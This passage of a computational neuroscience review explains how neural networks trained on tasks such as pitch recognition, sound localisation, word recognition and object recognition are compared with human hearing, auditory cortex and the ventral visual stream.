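Hair cells in the cochlea turn vibration into electrical signals and smooth out the fastest changes, which limits the frequencies at which phase locking can occur. The simulated ear originally had a limit of 3,000 Hz, a common assumption for humans. Saddler and colleagues retrained the ten best architectures with limits of 50, 320, 1,000, 6,000 and 9,000 Hz. The 50 Hz limit removes almost all the timing information, leaving only information about which places along the cochlea respond.

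Lower phase-locking limits removed information, so the networks became worse at telling F0s apart. With limits of 1,000 and 50 Hz, the smallest detectable difference also rose above 1 per cent at a lower harmonic number than before. The networks with little phase locking did worse with louder tones, which people do not. This is probably because loud sounds drive many fibres close to their maximum rate, which flattens the peaks that place information depends on. Raising the limit above 3,000 Hz changed little.

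A network with only place information might fail because 100 fibres sample the cochlea too coarsely, so the researchers gave the 50 Hz networks 1,000 fibres. The networks' thresholds improved modestly, but the pattern still didn't resemble that of people. This is good evidence that human pitch perception uses phase locking, although it doesn't identify the neurons that read the timing. Physiologists have not found a mechanism that reads it from one ear's input.

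Changing the width of the cochlear filters mattered much less. Thresholds still changed from good to poor near the sixth harmonic whether the filters were half the normal width or double, and even when an artificial cochlea separated every harmonic equally well. Filters half as wide should separate about twice as many harmonics, so if people depend on low-numbered harmonics because the cochlea separates only those, good performance should have extended to higher harmonic numbers. Halving the width improved the best threshold only from 0.32 to 0.27 per cent.

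In another test, Saddler and colleagues rescaled the fibres' activity so that all had the same average, which erases the peaks. This barely affected the networks, even without retraining. The cochlea probably still needs some frequency selectivity, since otherwise fibres could not lock to single harmonics. It remains unexplained why networks with broader filters did worse on tones with only high-numbered harmonics, since broader filters should have strengthened the rhythm that such harmonics produce together.

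The researchers also replaced the simulated ear with 100 filters that learned from the raw sound along with the rest of the network. The learned filters differed from the cochlea's and were biased towards low frequencies, and the networks could extract little from high-numbered harmonics. These networks were clearly less human-like in two of the five experiments. So the task of naming F0 is not enough to explain why the cochlea is as it is. Smith and Lewicki's efficient codes for speech had come much closer to the ear's filters, and an ear has to serve many tasks besides pitch.

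### Changing the sounds

The filters of the cochlea therefore do not explain why low-numbered harmonics matter so much. Saddler and colleagues looked for the reason in the training sounds. Speech and music have most of their energy at low frequencies, so their low-numbered harmonics usually stand out most in noisy places. A listener who learns from such sounds gets the most practice with those harmonics.

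To test this, the researchers kept the normal ear and filtered the low frequencies out of the speech and music. Networks trained on these high-pass sounds depended much less on low-numbered harmonics. Filtering out the high frequencies instead strengthened this dependence. The high-pass networks also discriminated transposed tones better than pure tones, the opposite of the human result.

Filtering speech changes it in many ways, so the researchers also trained networks on artificial tones. When the tones had the same average spectrum as the natural sounds, and the same variation around it, the networks again relied on low-numbered harmonics, as people do. When the researchers inverted the average spectrum, so that most of the energy was at high frequencies, the networks did well only on tones with high-numbered harmonics. These networks' thresholds had a correlation of −0.98 with human thresholds.

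A normal cochlea is evidently compatible with either pattern, so the human pattern is not an unavoidable result of how the cochlea works. This makes the spectrum of natural sounds a good candidate for the cause. A sceptic could reply that any learner does best on sounds like those it has practised on, and Saddler and colleagues accept this description of their result. It can also explain human hearing if people's ears and brains have adapted to the sounds around them, but experiments on networks cannot test that assumption.

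Networks trained in background noise could find F0 when the first few harmonics were missing. With less noise in training, this ability weakened, and thresholds rose sharply once the lowest harmonic was above the second. A network trained without noise can rely on the first harmonic because it is always audible, but noise may drown it out. Hearing the pitch of a missing fundamental may therefore be a side effect of having to hear in noise.

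The networks were trained on an enormous number of labelled examples, which no infant receives, and only on speech and instrument sounds. These choices could affect the details of the match. The conclusions about phase locking, filters and spectra are safer because they come from comparing networks that share these limitations.

### Worlds without echoes, noise or natural sounds

People locate a sound using small differences in its arrival time and level at the two ears. The outer ear, head and torso also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others depending on the sound's direction, which especially helps people judge the height of its source. Echoes make this harder because they arrive from directions other than the source's.

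In *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted* (2020, published in a journal in 2022), Francl and McDermott trained networks to report a sound's direction in simulated rooms with echoes and background noise. The networks received the sounds through simulated human ears. According to MIT News' *Where did that sound come from?*, the researchers trained and tested about 1,500 architectures, kept the best ten, and used more than 400 training sounds, including voices, animals, engines and thunder.

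The networks also worked outside the simulation. When Francl and McDermott put microphones in a mannequin's ears and played sounds in a real conference room, the networks located the sounds about as well as people do in quiet surroundings. Like people who cannot move their heads, they sometimes confused front and back. A network trained with two microphones but no head or outer ears did worse.

In simulated listening tests, the networks relied mainly on time differences between the ears for low-pitched sounds and on level differences for high-pitched ones, as people do. When the researchers replaced the simulated ears with recordings from 45 other people's ears, the networks generally lost the ability to judge a sound's height but could still tell left from right, as happens to people with moulds in their ears. The networks also showed the precedence effect, in which people hear two clicks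 from different places, a few thousandths of a second apart, as one click at the place of the first.

Hearing scientists had long suspected that the precedence effect is an adaptation to echoes, because an echo always arrives after the direct sound. Francl and McDermott tested this and other possible adaptations by retraining the networks in three unnatural worlds.

| Training world | Human effect that changed most |
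|---|---|
| No echoes | The precedence effect, which disappeared; reliance on time differences also changed |
| No background noise | Better localisation of sounds that span more frequencies |
| Only bursts of noise in narrow frequency bands | Loss of height judgement with another person's ears |

All three worlds produced networks that were less like people overall and less accurate in the real conference room. Each world disturbed different effects, mostly for understandable reasons, which suggests that the cause was not simply worse training. A sound with only a narrow band of frequencies reveals little about how the outer ear has changed its spectrum, so networks trained on such sounds never learned to use that cue, and changing their ears did not impair them. Removing noise or natural sounds left the precedence effect largely intact, which makes echoes one of the best-supported explanations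 in this field, at least for networks of this type.

People can localise only about three sources at a time, and MIT News reports that the networks got worse at localising sounds in much the same way as the researchers added sources. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* describes another localisation network, which gives a probability for every direction instead of a single answer, so researchers can compare its uncertainty with people's confidence.

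### How precise spike timing has to be

The pitch study left open whether phase locking matters for hearing in general. In *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, Saddler and McDermott (2024) trained networks to locate sounds and to recognise voices and words, using a more realistic simulated ear with spikes from 32,000 fibres on each side. For each task, they set the limit of phase locking to 3,000, 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz and compared the networks on accuracy in noise and similarity to people.

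| Task | Cost of lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz | Most human-like limit |
|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds | Average error 6.4 degrees larger | 1,000 Hz |
| Recognising voices | Accuracy 10.5 points lower | 320 Hz and above, with little difference between them |
| Recognising words | Accuracy 2.1 points lower | 320 Hz and above, with little difference between them |

For locating sounds, phase locking improved accuracy up to about 1,000 Hz and no further. For voices, most of the improvement came between 50 and 320 Hz, which includes the fundamental frequency of most human speech. In both tasks, similarity to people levelled off or peaked at about the same limit as accuracy. This is more informative than a match at one setting because it suggests a reason for the match: the brain uses precise timing only as far as it helps with the task.

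The study also suggests why people's sensitivity to time differences between the ears falls quickly above 1,000 Hz and is gone by about 1,500 Hz, although the auditory nerve probably keeps precise timing up to 3,000 Hz or more. Networks with the 3,000 Hz limit were more sensitive than people at these frequencies, and could detect differences of about 20 millionths of a second in tones of up to 2,500 Hz. In the brain, signals from the two ears have to cross several synapses before they meet, and each crossing loses some precision. Saddler and McDermott imitated this by making the first layers process each ear separately and blur the timing slightly. The networks then lost sensitivity at high frequencies, as people do, but located natural sounds in noise just as well as before.

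So bringing the two signals together earlier may have offered little evolutionary advantage, possibly because time differences become ambiguous at high frequencies. At 1,500 Hz a cycle lasts 0.67 milliseconds, about as long as sound takes to pass around the head, so a delay of one cycle can't be distinguished from no delay. The results are equally consistent with phase locking stopping at a lower frequency in the human auditory nerve than in other mammals. Nobody has measured phase locking in the human nerve directly.

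People recognise a familiar voice less well when a computer raises or lowers its F0. Networks with phase locking had the same difficulty, while those with the 50 Hz limit were less affected than people. This is probably because phase locking makes pitch a useful cue to who is speaking, even in noise, so listeners with phase locking rely on pitch and do worse when it changes. Changing F0 had no such effect on word recognition in people or networks.

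The evidence that phase locking matters for recognising words comes mainly from one experiment. When researchers replace the fine detail of the speech wave with steady tones, people need the speech to be louder relative to the noise. Networks with higher phase-locking limits showed this effect, but those with the 50 Hz limit did not. The effect was larger in networks trained on both words and voices (5.8 decibels) than in those trained on words alone (4.1 decibels). People may therefore recognise words as they do partly because they use some of the same processing to recognise voices, which depends more on timing.

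A network without phase locking might do badly because its training failed to find the best use of the remaining information. Saddler and McDermott checked this by having networks tell apart two pure tones, a task for which the best possible performance is known. Networks with the 50 Hz limit came close to the ideal observer that uses only firing rates, and networks with the 3,000 Hz limit came close to the one that also uses timing. This does not guarantee that training works as well for speech, where no ideal observer exists for comparison.

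Saddler and McDermott found no evidence that human speech perception uses phase locking above 320 Hz, but a speech experiment that required fine judgements of pitch might reveal some, because the pitch networks needed a limit above 1,000 Hz to behave like people. The question matters in practice because most cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve electrically, discard much of the fine timing. *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* trained networks on nerve activity from either a normal ear or a simulated implant, again to recognise words in noise or to locate sounds.

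### Following one voice among several

At a party, people can follow one speaker and ignore another who is just as loud. When an animal attends to a feature, neurons that prefer it often respond more strongly, as though something had multiplied their activity. In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) asked whether such multiplication is enough to produce human listening behaviour.

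Their network first heard a cue, a two-second clip of one person speaking. It then heard a mixture containing different words from the same person, along with other voices or noises, and had to name the word that person said in the middle of the clip, out of 800 possible words. If *m*ᵢ is a unit's average activity during the cue and *a*ᵢ its activity during the mixture, the network replaces *a*ᵢ with

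*a*ᵢ′ = *g*(*m*ᵢ) · *a*ᵢ,

where *g* is an S-shaped function that rises with *m*ᵢ. Suppose one unit prefers low voices and another high ones, and the mixture activates both equally, at 1. After a cue from a low voice, *g* might be 0.8 for the first unit and 0.2 for the second, so the low voice now has four times as much influence on the next layer. That layer begins by normalising its input, which keeps the overall level of activity under control.

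Griffith and colleagues built this multiplication into the network, but training determined how strongly to apply it at each stage and which features of a voice to use. The training objective rewarded only the correct word.

The trained networks performed about as well as 195 human listeners across many levels and types of background sound. They followed a voice better when the competing speaker was of the other sex or spoke Mandarin instead of English, and worse when all the speech was whispered. Moving the competing voices to the sides helped them about as much as it helps people, and so did using the precedence effect to make a voice only seem to come from elsewhere.

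People sometimes report the other speaker's word, more often when the two speakers are of the same sex. The networks made these mistakes under the same conditions, though slightly less often. Since the networks have no lapses of attention, many of these errors may be unavoidable when two voices share the same features. Such lapses could account for the extra errors people make.

Griffith and colleagues also used the network to look for effects they could then test in people. They ran it on every combination of positions for the wanted and unwanted voices, which would take far too long with human listeners, and two patterns stood out:

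- Separating the voices horizontally helped much more than separating them vertically by the same angle. Earlier studies of vertical separation had given mixed results. In a new experiment, 33 people showed the same difference.
- When the wanted voice was straight ahead, a small separation was enough to help. When it was off to one side, the other voice had to be much further away. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had tested this before, and 28 people again showed the predicted pattern.

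In MIT News' *How the brain handles the “cocktail party problem”*, McDermott calls this use of a model "an engine for discovery". These predictions are better evidence than a fit to known results, because the researchers could not have chosen their network to produce them. People did somewhat better overall than the network in both experiments. They started at about its level and improved with practice, while the network's weights were fixed.

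To see whether the multiplication mattered, Griffith and colleagues trained four alternatives. One received the cue as an additional input and had no gains. The other three applied gains only at the first stage, only at the last, or after normalisation instead of before it. The typical difference between human and network scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07 for the main version and between 0.13 and 0.22 for the alternatives. The alternatives also tended to do the task worse, which may partly explain why they matched humans less closely. Griffith and colleagues think a large enough network without gains, trained on enough data, could probably learn to do the same thing.

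Although the network's design allowed gains at every stage, the wanted voice came to dominate only in the later stages, much as attention in people has its clearest effects beyond the primary auditory cortex. A network with random weights did not show this pattern.

In vision, a cueing effect has even emerged in a network with no attention mechanism. *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network* (Chapman and Denison, 2025) describes a network by Srivastava and colleagues that detected a tilted line better inside a box where the line usually appeared. Chapman and Denison attribute this effect to learned associations that lack the flexibility of human attention.

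### Which networks predict the auditory cortex

All these comparisons concern behaviour. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, compared networks with brain activity. They used recordings from 28 people who had listened to 165 natural sounds in a scanner that measures blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. For each small block of auditory cortex, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's unit activities to the block's responses to 83 of the sounds, then tested how well that sum predicted its responses to the other 82.

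They tested 19 networks, nine from other groups and ten of their own, and compared them with an older model of the auditory cortex, a hand-designed set of filters for patterns in frequency and time. Fifteen networks predicted brain responses better than the older model. With their trained weights shuffled, all the networks did worse than the older model, so the architecture and fitting procedure alone could not explain the success. In most networks, the middle layers best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted responses in the areas around it.

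Four of the networks from other groups did worse than the old filters, even though engineers had trained them on a lot of sound for tasks such as transcribing speech or separating voices. Being good at a task with sound is evidently not enough to beat the filters. These networks differed in too many ways for the researchers to tell why, so they looked for the reason in their own networks, where they could change one thing at a time.

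Networks trained to recognise words or speakers in background noise predicted brain responses better than the same networks trained on clean speech. The advantage held for both architectures, both groups of listeners, and even responses to music, so better handling of speech cannot fully explain it.

The task had a more specific effect. Three of the tasks used the same sounds and differed only in whether the labels gave the word, the speaker or the background sound, so any difference between the resulting networks must come from the task. Networks trained on words or speakers generally gave the best predictions of speech-selective responses, while those trained on background sounds, which included many kinds of music, best predicted responses selective for pitch and for music. Networks trained to name musical genres, using a different set of recordings, did not predict the music responses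 as well.

A weighted sum can leave out whatever in a network has no counterpart in the brain, so Tuckute and colleagues added a stricter test that uses all the units at once. It measures whether pairs of sounds that produce similar activity in the network also do so in the brain. Most networks still did only slightly better than the old filters, and all of them matched the brain much less closely than one person's responses matched the average of the others'. On both tests, the best network had been trained on words, speakers and background sounds together.

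## The ventral stream: is object recognition what it is for?

People can name a chair at once, even though its image on the retina changes whenever it turns, moves away or falls into shadow. The ventral stream, which supports this ability, runs from V1 through areas such as V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), on the underside of the brain. The obvious functional explanation for IT's responses to images is that primates need to recognise objects.

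This explanation is harder to check than those for the retina or V1. Ganglion cells have centre-surround receptive fields, so researchers can check whether a trained network develops them too. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told The Transmitter that in later areas it is harder to find a simple feature that explains how the neurons respond. Researchers therefore compare the responses of a whole brain area with the activity of a whole network.

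### Comparing a network with a brain area

The most common method is linear prediction, which Tuckute and colleagues used for the auditory cortex. A weighted sum of the network's units imitates one neuron:

*r̂*(image) = Σ *w*ᵢ *a*ᵢ(image) + *b*.

Here *a*ᵢ is the activity of unit *i*, and the researcher fits the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *b*. The network's neural predictivity is how accurately the sum predicts neural responses to new images.

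Even a perfect model would make errors, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time the same image appears. The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could reach despite this variation. If 40 per cent of the variance in a neuron's responses is random, the ceiling is 60 per cent, and a network that predicts 30 per cent of the variance has explained half of what it could. For human brain scans, researchers often estimate the ceiling from how well the average of the other participants' responses predicts each person's responses.

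Representational similarity analysis, which Tuckute and colleagues used as their stricter test, needs no fitting. The researcher measures how differently a brain area responds to each pair of images, usually as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity, and does the same for the network. The score is the correlation between the two lists of differences. Here is an invented example with three images:

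| Pair of images | Brain area | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman and dog | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| woman and chair | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| dog and chair | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Network A scores 0.98 because it treats the woman and the dog as similar, as the brain area does. Network B scores −0.47. It treats the dog and the chair as similar, perhaps because both are brown.

Both methods can miss differences in what individual units respond to, as Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) point out in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*. Suppose a brain area has one neuron for faces and one for places, while a network has one unit whose activity is the sum of the two neurons' activities and another whose activity is the difference. Weighted sums of the units reproduce both neurons exactly, and the distances between images keep the same proportions,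 so the network can get a perfect score even though neither unit resembles either neuron.

### Better at recognition, better at predicting IT

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The animals viewed 5,760 images of computer-generated objects from eight categories, such as boats and faces, against unrelated backgrounds. When the objects varied greatly in position, size and angle, a simple classifier could identify their categories from the IT recordings about as well as people could from the images. With the V4 recordings, it did about as well as people only when the objects varied little.

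The researchers then tested thousands of small convolutional networks with one to three layers. The weights were random, not trained by gradient descent, and the networks differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers and the thresholds of the units. Among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, those that were better at categorising objects also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55. Among 2,043 networks from a search for good categorisation, the correlation was 0.78. No single setting was nearly as closely related to IT prediction as categorisation performance was. In a third search, the researchers selected networks directly for predicting IT, and the best of these predicted it no better than the best categorisers did.

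Yamins and colleagues next built a larger network with four layers and chose its settings to perform well on different objects and categories. Its last layer predicted 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer predicted V4 best, at 51.7 per cent, although they had not designed that layer for any particular purpose.

The researchers tested whether an object's category is enough to predict the responses of neurons that prefer faces or chairs, using a hypothetical observer given every correct label. It predicted IT responses better than chance but much worse than the network did, and it explained almost none of the variance in V4. They concluded that a model needs both good categorisation and a layered architecture to predict these responses well.

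In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) suggested that IT-like features require training with labels. They compared 37 model representations with similarity patterns from human brain scans and monkey recordings. IT separates animate from inanimate things and groups human faces with animal faces, but none of the models trained without labels did either. AlexNet, which was trained with labels, matched IT best, and its last layers came close to the noise ceiling for human IT. It reached the ceiling only after the researchers recombined its features to emphasise divisions such as animate versus inanimate.

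However, AlexNet was the only deep network in the comparison. Most of the models that did not use labels were older designs, built by hand or trained on far fewer images. The comparison therefore could not show whether AlexNet matched IT because it was trained with labels or because it was a more powerful network.

### Learning without labels

No infant hears the names of a million objects. Contrastive learning does without labels by treating every image as its own category. The version in Konkle and Alvarez (2022), *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, works like this:

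1. The computer takes a photograph and makes five altered copies by cropping, rescaling and changing the colours.
2. The network turns each copy into a list of 128 numbers, scaled so that every list is a point on the surface of a sphere.
3. Training moves the five points towards their average, which serves as the photograph's "prototype".
4. Training also moves them away from the points of 4,096 recently seen images, which the computer keeps in memory.

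Without the fourth step, the network could satisfy the third by putting every image at the same point. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) explains that some related methods prevent this without comparing different images.

A common form of the objective is

*L* = −log [ exp(*z*·*p*/τ) / (exp(*z*·*p*/τ) + Σ exp(*z*·*m*ₖ/τ)) ],

where *z* is the point for one copy, *p* is the prototype and the *m*ₖ are the remembered images. The product *z*·*p* is 1 when the two points coincide and falls as they move apart, and τ sets how sharply the objective reacts to such differences. Suppose τ is 0.5, *z*·*p* is 0.9, and there are two remembered images with products of 0.1 and −0.2. The fraction is 0.76, so *L* is 0.27. If *z*·*p* were only 0.3, *L* would be 0.71. This is the same −log *p* that researchers use for naming objects, except that the "name" is the individual photograph.

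The network is trained without labels showing which photographs contain dogs. But dogs look alike, so features that distinguish every photograph from the others tend to place dogs close together. Konkle and Alvarez checked this by guessing each image's label from the labels of its nearest neighbours on the sphere. With 1,000 possible labels, the guesses were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the same architecture trained with labels and below 4 per cent for an untrained one.

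Despite this gap in accuracy, the contrastive networks matched human brain scans as well as the supervised ones. The scans recorded responses to two sets of images, one showing eight items at five orientations and the other showing 72 everyday inanimate objects. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the contrastive network did better or the difference was not statistically significant. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the supervised networks were never significantly better. Newer contrastive networks that categorised more accurately did not match the scans any better.

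In the front part of the ventral stream, though, the contrastive networks accounted for 32 per cent of the explainable variance in responses to the 72 objects, and the supervised networks for 28 per cent. Because both left most of the variance unexplained, their tie here is weaker evidence than their tie on the first set of images, which was near the noise ceiling. In early visual areas, untrained networks did about as well as trained ones, so only the later areas provide much evidence about training.

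Zhuang, Yamins and colleagues (2021) also found, in *Unsupervised neural network models of the ventral visual stream*, that contrastive networks predicted V1, V4 and IT about as well as supervised networks did. Networks trained to reproduce their input or predict the next video frame did worse, so the choice of task still matters. *A Visual Encoding Model Based on Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) found that a contrastive network predicted several human visual areas as well as a supervised network with the same architecture, or slightly better. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) reports that contrastive networks also develop units selective for particular categories, such as faces.

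These results contradict the conclusion that labels are necessary, but contrastive learning also relies on assumptions. The researcher chooses which alterations the network should treat as leaving an image the same. Cropping and rescaling teach the network to tolerate changes in position and size, which are also the changes that make object recognition hard. The photographs usually come from ImageNet, whose makers collected images by object category, and many show one object close up and near the centre. The training therefore includes some of the demands of object recognition, even without labels.

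### Is it the task or the images?

Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) argue in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that when a trained network fails to match the brain, any of its assumptions about architecture, training data, objective or learning rule could be at fault.

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021), in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, changed the training set. The usual one, ImageNet, has 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog but no category for people. Their alternative, ecoset, has 1.5 million images in 565 categories. They chose the categories, which include "man", "woman" and "child", from concrete nouns that are frequent in film and television subtitles. They trained ten copies of each of two architectures on each dataset, then compared the networks' similarity patterns with those in two sets of human brain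 scans, without fitting any weights to the brain data.

Training on ecoset improved the match with higher visual areas for both architectures and both sets of scans, by up to 17 percentage points of the explainable variance. The improvement persisted when the researchers equalised the number of categories and images, and it was greater for animate objects, although ecoset contains a smaller share of them than ImageNet. Mehrer and colleagues call the benefits modest. Switching datasets also changed both the photographs and the category names the networks had to learn. Contrastive training on both datasets could separate the two effects.

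In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared many existing networks, looking for pairs that differed mainly in architecture, task or training images. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026), they found that very different architectures can match the brain equally well, and that the variety of the training images has the most consistent effect.

Höfling and colleagues' own measurements point the same way. They compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people watching three-second video clips. Of these networks, 26 shared an architecture called ResNet-50 and a training set of 4 million indoor scenes, and differed only in their task. Other ResNet-50 networks had learned from ImageNet. The table gives scores from similarity analysis, where 1 means that the network resembles a person's brain area as much as another person's does:

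| Training images | Training task | V1 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | Removing noise | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Indoor scenes | Naming objects | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | Naming objects | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | Contrastive learning | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Among networks trained on the same images, those trained to remove noise matched V1 better and those trained to name objects matched V4 better, as one would expect if later areas serve recognition. But the difference in V4 is small. Training on ImageNet instead of indoor scenes more than tripled the V4 score for the same task, while replacing labels with contrastive learning hardly changed it. Different groups trained the indoor and ImageNet networks, using different procedures, so the images may not account for the whole gap.

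The task also affects which layer of a network corresponds to which brain area. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) found that V4 usually matched a later layer than V1. But both areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points. The architecture alone therefore does not produce the brain's order of processing.

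### When better recognition stops helping

If IT is a good solution to object recognition, networks should keep becoming more like it as they get better at recognising objects. By 2023 they had apparently started to become less like it. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) examined 104 networks on Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well networks predict recordings from monkeys. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict neurons' responses less well on all three sets of IT recordings.

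They found the same trend when they compared 135 networks with recordings from two other monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but the researchers moved each one relative to the animal's gaze to map how strongly the neurons responded to each part. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and the surroundings where a face would normally appear. In a network with 84.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, the units that best predicted the neurons responded strongly to the background instead. Self-supervised training did not help.

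Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks with an additional objective, which rewarded them for relying on the parts of an image that people had marked as important in an online game. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others, so the architectures were evidently capable of a closer match. But the result doesn't help explain why IT relies on those parts, because the researchers supplied that information from human behaviour. The recordings also came only from patches of IT that the researchers had located by their response to faces.

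Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf approached the question in 2024 by training more than 600 networks with systematically different sizes and amounts of data. The match with neurons levelled off as the networks and training sets grew. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended this to eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. They describe the trend with the curve

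*S* = *E* − *A*(*X* + 10^λ)^(−α),

where *S* is the match with the brain, *X* is the amount of training data, computation or network size, and *E* is the level that *S* approaches. The other constants determine how quickly it gets there. When *X* is large and α is 0.3, for example, ten times as much data halves the remaining distance to *E*. If *E* is 0.6 and a network scores 0.4, multiplying the data by ten raises the score to 0.5, and multiplying it by ten again raises it only to 0.55.

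More training images helped more than larger networks did. Architecture mattered when training was short. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the ventral stream, did much better than vision transformers at first, but with more training the transformers caught up and could overtake it.

In this study, networks that named objects more accurately matched the brain better on average, but there was little further gain among the most accurate. Linsley and colleagues found a decline instead. The range of networks tested may explain part of the conflict, since a collection with many poorly trained networks will show a rising trend even if the best ones differ little. Levelling off is the safer conclusion, because Gokce and colleagues controlled how the networks were trained and used a wider range of recordings. Under either result, IT does not become steadily easier to predict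 as networks approach and pass human accuracy.

When Gokce and colleagues continued training networks on brain recordings as well as object names, the networks matched the brain slightly better but named objects less accurately. One vision transformer's average match rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. At this level, the changes that improve a network's object naming are no longer quite the same as those that make it more like the brain.

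The score also depends heavily on how the comparison is done. When Gokce and colleagues used more recordings to fit the weighted sums, predictions improved for every set of brain responses, and this had a larger effect than any change to the networks. If extrapolated, the fitted curves for four of the eight sets would eventually reach a perfect score, which raises the question of how much we can learn about a network from a high score in linear prediction.

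### A network that predicts everything

The dorsal stream, which runs along the top of the brain, guides actions such as reaching, and a lateral stream responds to movement and social interaction. If recognition explains the ventral stream in particular, a network trained to recognise objects should match it better than the other two. Marvi and colleagues compared AlexNet with all three streams in four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs:

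| Method | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Similarity analysis | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Sparse component alignment | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The scales differ, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The ventral stream has no advantage under linear prediction. The last row comes from Marvi and colleagues' own method, which breaks the responses of each stream or network into 20 components that can only add to one another. In the ventral stream, some components respond mainly to faces, places, bodies, food or text. The method counts two images as alike if the same component responds most strongly to both. It therefore depends on what the components respond to, which the other two methods can miss.

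This is some of the better evidence that the match is related to what the ventral stream does. But networks trained without labels showed the same pattern, so this evidence does not favour naming over contrastive learning. Also, still photographs may reveal too little of what the lateral and dorsal streams do. When Marvi and colleagues required each component of a network to match one component of the brain, the similarity was only modest in every stream.

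Höfling and colleagues found the same weakness in linear prediction when they used video clips. The best networks predicted almost every visual area at least as well as another person's brain did, so the test could hardly separate them. Similarity analysis had not reached this limit, but it often produced ties too. The researchers counted a network as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the latter's margin of error. V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict missing parts of videos, had the highest overall score. For many areas, it tied with networks trained on quite different tasks, such as matching photographs to captions or working out the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

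To tell such networks apart, Höfling and colleagues looked at how each brain area relates to all the others. They compared activity in one person's V1, for example, with activity in another person's V1, V2, V4 and so on, across 19 areas. The resulting list of scores is V1's alignment pattern. A network layer that resembles V1 should produce a similar list when the researchers compare it with the same areas. The final score is the correlation between the two lists. In this invented example with four areas, both networks match V1 equally well:

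| | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Network A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.19 |

Network A matches every area half as well as the other person's V1 does, so its scores have the same proportions across areas. Network B matches the face area as well as it matches V1. It is useful for predicting V1, but V1 should predict face-responsive areas poorly, so Network B contains something that V1 does not.

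The brain's patterns were very consistent from person to person and differed between areas. For six of the 19 areas, they also resembled the anatomical connections between areas, measured in 1,065 other people. No network reproduced the patterns as well as one brain reproduced another's. The networks with the highest ordinary scores were often not the best on this test, and V-JEPA 2 did poorly for most areas. Höfling and colleagues found that, for most areas, few networks were among the best on both tests.

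Their result does not show which difference between networks and brains is responsible. People watching the same clip may look at and attend to the same things, which could make their brain patterns agree for reasons unrelated to recognition. The networks processed each clip without eye movements or selective attention. Still, the test rules out the easiest argument that a network resembles a brain area, which is that it predicts the area's activity well.

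### Recognition as a function and as a way of learning

IT could be for recognising objects even if it can learn without labels. Konkle and Alvarez's proposal concerns the immediate goal of learning, which in their networks is to tell individual images apart. Evolution could have favoured brains that learn this way because the resulting features make objects easy to recognise. The success of contrastive networks therefore counts against the idea that naming objects shapes IT during a person's life, but not against the idea that IT is useful for recognition.

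The harder problem for the functional explanation is that object recognition seems to allow many different solutions. The explanation relies on what Höfling and colleagues call the contravariance principle, that a demanding task has few good solutions. This principle fits the 2014 results, in which networks that categorised objects better also predicted IT responses better. It fits less well with networks that recognise objects as accurately as people do but rely on the background, or relate to other brain areas in the wrong proportions.

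Höfling and colleagues suggest that much of the match may come from features that any learner would acquire from natural images, whatever its task. This would explain why the choice of training images matters so much and why networks trained on such different tasks get similar scores. It would also mean that IT is partly adapted to the statistics of natural images, as V1 is, and only partly to a task.

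Comparing the 26 networks trained on indoor scenes is a good way to separate these two influences, since the networks differ only in their task. But all of them matched the brain much less well than the other networks did, probably in part because living rooms and corridors are a poor sample of what people see. Repeating the comparison with more varied images would better test whether recognition in particular makes a network resemble IT.

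## Face perception: is special treatment of faces a result of the task?

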